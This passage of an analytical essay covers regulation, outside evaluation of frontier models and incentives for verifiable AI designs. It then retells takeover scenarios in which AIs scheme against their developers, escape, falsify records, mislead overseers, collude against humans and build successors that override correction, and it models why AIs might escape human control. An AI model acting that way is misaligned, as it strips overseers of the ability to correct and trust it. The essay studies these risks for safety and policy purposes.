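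The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of the rules until December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally accepted those dates in May 2026. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and developers can rely on a code of practice until standards are ready.

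SB 813, a 2025 California bill, originally would have rewarded developers for getting their AI systems certified by helping protect them in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Private organisations approved by the state would have issued the certificates. If a developer expected to pay $200 million in damages and a certificate halved that, the certificate would be worth $100 million.

Such a *safe harbour* can weaken the incentive to build trustworthy systems if the test is poor. Ordinary liability at least makes developers pay more when their systems do more harm. If opaque systems could get the certificate as easily as verifiable ones, it would reduce this difference in what developers pay and leave victims with more of the losses.

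SB 813 did not pass in 2025. That year California enacted SB 53, a frontier AI law that requires companies to disclose how they manage severe risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. These rules produce information about companies' safety practices but let developers choose the architecture.

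### Permission that depends on outside checks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers' freedom to build stronger models to depend partly on outside checks. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company's accompanying proposal included fines tied to worldwide revenue.

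Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further by outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. The law would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build such systems, called the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless (Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. A rise in a single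 morning's trading is poor evidence that investors reward restraint.

Evaluators have already started work inside Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto its reports but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so part of this work could involve looking inside the networks.

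The blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. METR can publish its findings, which may embarrass a company into acting, but it can't stop a release.

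### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that the available evidence falls far short of verification. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

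METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight, relied entirely on the company's internal report, and came before METR's employee-like access began. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company checked it.

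The safety case consists of probability judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour as "very unlikely" on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the models' particular training, and an alignment assessment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

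Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose 20% of models had dangerous hidden goals, and half of those recognised a test and behaved well in it. A model that passed would still have about an 11% chance of being dangerous. A second test would reduce this to about 6% if it caught half of the remaining dangerous models. If those models recognised the second test too, the chance would stay at 11%, and adding similar tests would not lower it.

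Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily let them show the public what they learn. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using extensive private data from the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a companion review, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

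A customer or trading partner still has to trust METR's conclusions, even if METR has good reasons for them. METR's assessment could support a sale or an insurance policy, but not a merger between AIs. The main reason for thinking the current models safe is their limited capability, which would not apply to a powerful successor.

### What a rule about architecture would need

Opaque networks can qualify under all four schemes:

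| Scheme | Reward | Who checks | What an opaque network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Property and contracts, with limited liability for owners | Partners check signatures, and courts act after a harm | Registration and a key |
| EU standards | Easier proof of compliance | Usually the developer | Tests, documents and instructions that follow the standards |
| SB 813, as first proposed | Protection in lawsuits | Private certifiers approved by the state | Whatever evidence the certifier accepts |
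| Amodei's proposals | Permission to go ahead with stronger models | Government and outside evaluators | A convincing risk assessment and good test results |

In every row, *e* from the earlier inequality is close to *p*. The schemes reward evidence about behaviour and about how companies manage risk, which may well make AI safer. They would reward a verifiable architecture only if it made that evidence much easier to produce.

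To reward verifiable designs, a rule would need a standard that opaque networks fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about audits before there is much to audit. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good benchmark scores may show only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

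One standard would measure how well people can find hidden faults. A regulator could have one team secretly alter some copies of a system, for example by making them favour certain suppliers on rare occasions, and ask a second team to identify those copies by inspecting their design without running them. If the inspectors found every alteration in 60 randomly chosen cases, the regulator could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 5% of such faults. They would also have to clear nearly all the unaltered copies, so that they could not pass by rejecting every copy. Today's large networks would probably fail this test, since language models have trouble finding planted faults even in networks with about a thousand weights. The test would cover only the kinds of faults the first team thought of.

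The rule would also need a checker with the skill to run such a test and no reason to favour the developer. Irene Solaiman, a policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Governments can't assume that such checkers exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticised an OpenAI policy plan for not stating the prerequisites for its most important duties, including evaluations of severe risks.

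Amodei's waiting period could provide a large enough reward. Suppose a law imposed a 90-day wait but cut it to 30 days for systems that passed the inspection test, and each day's head start was worth $20 million. Passing would then be worth $1.2 billion per model. With *p* at 0.8 and *e* at 0.1, a developer could justify spending up to $840 million on a verifiable design. That might pay for a lot of research, but it wouldn't make up for losing $2 billion in sales because the verifiable system was less capable.

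### Who would gain, and what the rule might freeze

Certification usually favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. A $5 million assessment would take half the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $10 million, but only 0.05% for a company with sales of $10 billion.

Large developers also have more influence over the test. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is leading the race he wants to slow. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, which would have overridden many state laws, was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei responded to criticism of Anthropic by listing safety measures that had hurt it commercially, including its support for SB 53.

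A rule about architecture could affect incumbents differently from the way ordinary certification does. The leading companies have invested heavily in opaque networks, so a strict inspection test would favour newcomers with readable designs, if any of those designs were competitive. The leading companies would therefore probably lobby for standards that accept risk reports and test results.

A rule could also lock in a method that doesn't work. *Trust but Verify* warns that lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. In interpretability, a law that required developers to label a network's internal features would have rewarded a technique whose labels can change when someone slightly rewords a sentence. A standard based on finding planted faults would stay useful longer because it specifies a result and lets developers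 choose the method. But developers could train their networks to look readable to the inspectors, so the regulator would have to keep inventing new faults.

Lawmakers could start with the parts of an agent that existing methods can verify. For instance, they could limit a company's liability for unauthorised payments if a short, proven program enforces its agent's spending limits. Courts and insurers could tell whether the company had such a program, and good test scores alone would not qualify an opaque network for the protection. As with other delegates, though, the network itself could stay opaque.

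## When the pressure would arrive: scenarios of rival superhuman AIs

Contracts, deposits and reputation secure most ordinary trade, so the strongest pressure toward verifiable designs would come from mergers and other irreversible deals between very powerful AI systems. By the time those deals are possible, people may no longer be choosing the designs. Laws can also reward verifiable designs, but only as long as people can enforce those laws.

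Two published scenarios imagine such deals in detail. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, was published in April 2025 with two alternative endings. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) comes from the same group, the AI Futures Project. Both are stories, so they can't show that their events are likely. They also don't support each other where they agree, because the second scenario took its ending from the first.

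Their dates are probably too early even by the group's own forecasts. In both, an AI outperforms every human AI researcher by September 2027. But in 2026, AI Futures Project put Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone at mid-2028. That milestone is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.

### How the rivals reach a deal

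In *AI 2027*, the leading American company, OpenBrain, runs an AI called Agent-4 that secretly works against the company. China's DeepCent is two months behind. In October 2027, warning signs leak to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In AI 2027's "race" ending, an AI called Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. In early 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, agree to support each other's interests against people. In 2029, after an arms race, they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, *Consensus-1*, will replace them both. Its official purpose is to help both countries flourish, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. In 2030, it kills almost everyone.

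In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with a more transparent model. A later version, Safer-4, is loyal to its American overseers. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and offers a deal. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to each side's power. They design Consensus-1 to enforce the bargain, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about a public treaty that conceals the real one.

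In the 2026 scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals and Agent-4 escapes. By December 2027, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI have enough weapons to threaten a catastrophe. They reach a settlement with Elara-3, which works for the US side, and the three again design Consensus-1. The new chips take nearly a year to make, so countries first shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining processors.

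| Storyline | When the AIs agree | What secures the deal | Who holds power by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Secret pact in early 2028, Consensus-1 in 2029 | Joint design, and monitors who watch the chips being replaced | The AIs, behind leaders who keep their titles |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | July 2028 | The same, with chips that run only Consensus-1 | A US committee of officials and executives; China's leaders have lost control without knowing it |
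| 2026 scenario | December 2027 | Mass shutdowns and inspections, then Consensus-1 during 2028 | Governments, under threat from AIs inside several armed forces |

As in Dai's 2008 proposal, only the successor has to satisfy all of these rivals. The original AIs can stay opaque, and none of them redesigns itself so that the others can read it.

*AI 2027* explains how a gradual replacement protects the two sides from each other. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its machines already run the new AI, it has to fight that 30% as well as its rival. But this doesn't protect either side from a mistake in Consensus-1. The scenario assumes that anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a written specification can also make it follow a treaty, and acknowledges that nobody can do this today. The 2026 scenario is less sure, since its AIs are "not entirely confident" that Consensus-1 will honour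 their bargain. Its author comments that the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, but OpenBrain also designed Agent-4 and would have been wrong to trust it for that reason.

### While people still choose the designs

In the first period, legibility puts developers at a disadvantage and mostly benefits overseers. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's Safer-1 reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead. It recovers partly because the government effectively closes five American competitors' projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By January 2028, Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, and people can still read its reasoning. The setback is temporary in this story, but a company without the government's help might not have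 survived long enough to recover.

In the 2026 scenario, a company called Elaris tries to keep its AI's reasoning in text without such help, because it values its reputation for reliability. But within months it falls so far behind that it switches to a faster internal format that people can't read, after new interpretability research helps it avoid the misbehaviour it saw in earlier attempts.

Trading partners' demands don't influence either company's choice. In this period, other AIs matter more as inspectors, but their inspections help people only if people can tell which AI to believe. In the 2026 scenario, the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for a week. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has altered its records and draws attention to Elara-3's suspicious behaviour, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The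 president still shuts Agent-4 down.

Governments may also refuse to let a rival inspect their systems. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China shares its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline. They agree instead to run a set of American-designed tests on their own computers, and DeepCent-2 passes, but by then it may control the security of those computers.

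Real proposals for agreements avoid this problem by checking other things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the scale of training by tracking AI chips and verifying what they are used for. *AI 2040*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, has since recommended a deal between the US and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" that would spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Such agreements could slow a race, but a developer could comply with them and still build an opaque network.

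### While agents trade under human law

In the second period, agents deal with one another on behalf of owners who can be taken to court. An owner who chooses a legible agent gives up some speed or capability, while the agent's trading partners save on inspection and avoid being cheated. The owner gains only if those partners offer better terms in return. With millions of deals, competition has plenty of opportunity to favour one design over another, but legible designs have little advantage because trading partners can use substitutes for inspection.

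This period could last for decades. An AI that can grow rich within the law has a reason to keep obeying it, because a war would destroy resources and the AI might lose it. On this view, powerful AIs would keep trading and compromising, and nobody would need to build a Consensus-1. The counterargument is that law protects people only while someone can enforce it. An AI might also regard the damage from a war on Earth as minor if winning would gain it most of the resources in space.

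The scenarios barely cover this period. In the race ending, Agent-5 already controls OpenBrain's computers by the time it becomes available to the public in 2028. The American economy then fills with AI agents, but they are copies of one system and have little need to inspect each other.

### When AIs design their successors

In the third period, the AI that designs a successor bears any downside of making it readable and also gets the benefit. In the race ending, readability even makes the AI more capable. Agent-4 works out how its own network operates, then rewrites much of it in code that is readable but "very long and arcane". Training had improved the network through small adjustments, which can leave it stuck with clumsy methods. Once Agent-4 understands those methods, it can replace them with better ones. It makes the resulting system, Agent-5, readable without any trading partner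 asking for it.

Joey Marcellino asked on LessWrong how superintelligences could prove things about each other's source code if that "code" was a neural network. A commenter replied that AIs might no longer be neural networks deep into an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly build better AIs. If so, designs that other AIs can check could arrive even if cooperation created no pressure for them. People might gain little from these designs if the AIs had reasons to keep humans from understanding them. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, Agent-4 gives its overseers needlessly confusing explanations of its research because they could use a clear one to bring it under control.

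An AI may also want to inspect its successor to protect itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that AIs should fear more capable AIs for the same reasons people do. In his example, an AI trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. It uses the same reward to train a better system, which discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting instead. The new system makes more paper clips, but to the first AI it is a dangerous competitor for metal.

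The first AI could avoid this by building its real goals into its successor. But those goals are scattered across billions of weights, so it would first have to interpret its own network. Salib thinks that recognising this danger is easier than improving an AI, but that solving it is harder. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. They might enforce the pause among themselves by showing one another their code, if they could understand it. They might also sabotage human research on stronger models.

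The prediction of a pause is doubtful because developers, not AIs, currently decide whether to build a stronger model. An AI that expects them to replace it anyway may prefer a successor it has shaped itself, even if it can't fully trust that successor. Agent-4 makes this choice in the race ending. Salib's argument is more convincing as a reason to want verifiable designs than as a prediction of a pause. An AI that builds its own successor also avoids the start-up problem, but the successor has to be readable only to the AI that built it.

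### Why human control could block a merger

AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people shut it down or change it. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or with one that answers to different people. Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If A's overseers keep their power over the merged system, B would be giving everything it owns to a machine that those overseers could later turn against it.

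Suppose staying separate is worth 6 points to B and merging is worth 10. After the merger, A's overseers redirect the successor with probability *p*, which leaves B with nothing. B gains from merging only if

10(1 − *p*) > 6,

so *p* must be below 40%. B may have no objection to human control as such, but it can't accept control that only the other side can use. If mergers decide who holds power, as Dai's merger argument implies, competition could reward AIs for becoming legible to each other and for escaping human control at the same time.

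In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1's duty to enforce the treaty takes precedence over any future order or attempt to retrain it. This is why DeepCent-2 can rely on the bargain, but it also means that people can't correct Consensus-1 if they later find a mistake.

### Writing shutdown into the deal

The two AIs could instead agree on a shutdown rule that treats both sides equally. For example, A's overseers could stop the successor but not redirect it, and stopping it would return to each side what it had brought. B would then get 6 points after a shutdown instead of nothing. Its expected payoff from merging would be

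10(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 10 − 4*p*,

which is above 6 unless shutdown is certain. Another rule could require overseers on both sides to approve any change to the successor's goals. People can read limits like these without understanding everything the successor wants.

Such rules would be hard to apply. After several years, the two sides' factories and discoveries may be impossible to separate. The successor might also resist a shutdown unless hardware outside its control enforced the rule. Joint approval requires overseers who know what they are approving, and in the slowdown ending, China's leaders don't know this.

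A partner that offered B a merger without a shutdown rule would still have a small advantage. At *p* = 5%, it would offer 10 points instead of 9.8. A law or a large group of corrigible AIs could outweigh such a small difference, but if many AIs were competing for partners, the difference could determine which alliance grew.

Verification could also help people keep control. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, imagine two nations whose AIs both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each AI can act immediately or wait for human approval:

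| | B waits | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 4 |
| **A acts** | A gets 4, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B were switched off, A would get 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it would defer to people. But if A expects B to act, A does better by acting too. Two AIs that would each accept human control in the other's absence can therefore both ignore that control when they face each other.

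Let *q* now be the chance that B waits. A does better by waiting if

6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*),

or if *q* is above one third. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, being certain that the other side will cooperate removes the reason not to. An AI bound by a readable rule such as "never act without approval" would gain by showing the rule to its rival, and people would keep control of both systems.

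This depends on the payoffs, which Agrawal and colleagues invented as an illustration. If acting first were worth more than 6 points, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an AI that proved it would wait would give its rival a reason to act first.

### Would people notice in time?

One argument for expecting a warning is that AIs will get better at coordinating gradually. Today's AIs can't merge their goals, so people would probably see limited alliances and a slow concentration of power before anything like Consensus-1. People could then pull back while the harm was still small. They might also hand over control while AIs were only somewhat better than humans at coordinating, leaving smarter successors to deal with the problem of perfect coordination. If this is right, demand for legible designs should appear in ordinary markets long before it influences a merger.

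But a gradual change can also be fast. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, 2029, the year of the treaty, begins a little over a year after the decision to keep using Agent-4. People also often notice a harm but fail to stop it, as they have with ransomware. An AI that might lose its advantage over people would have a reason to act before they caught up. Early deals could also be secret, as they are in both endings of *AI 2027*.

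Yudkowsky expects that people won be able to join agreements among superintelligences, partly because people can't reason reliably about the superintelligences' code. In a passage quoted in a discussion of Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity. Hanson finds it quite implausible that all such systems would naturally merge. The gradual view is more convincing for open trade, where prices and contracts leave records, than for private agreements between a few systems. The gradual view also depends on the pace of development, which the delay proposed in *AI 2040* would slow.

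### Signs before and after people lose control

The clearest early sign of this pressure would be a developer giving up some capability because its agent's trading partners wanted to inspect the design. For example, a company with a slower but legible agent might win a large contract over a competitor with an opaque agent, even though both offered the same price and deposit and no law or certificate favoured legibility. One such contract would prove little, but a growing price premium for inspectable agents would be good evidence. So would an owner changing its agent's design after a series of large deals collapsed because it had refused inspection.

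Overseers could check whether people were benefiting too by testing whether human inspectors were getting better at finding planted faults in the designs that won these deals. They would also need to be able to order changes to an agent and confirm, without relying on that agent or its copies, that the changes had been made. If inspectors were improving and overseers could confirm such changes, the pressure toward verifiable designs would have arrived while people could still use it.

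Readable code in a successor designed by an AI would be an ambiguous sign. In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with readable code, and Agent-5 is more capable than Agent-4. Agent-4 therefore gave up nothing to make it readable, so the design is no evidence that cooperation rewards legibility, though an overseer might welcome it as progress in safety. Agent-5 appears in November 2027, and the scenario describes the following month as probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

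It would probably be too late if rival AIs presented governments with a finished treaty that depended on a successor they had designed, especially if the successor's instructions overrode later corrections. Evidence that the AIs had secretly agreed on the terms beforehand would be another late sign. Verification might still work well at that point. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States replaces all its old chips under international monitoring, and the monitors can confirm that the new ones run Consensus-1 without learning what Consensus-1 will do.
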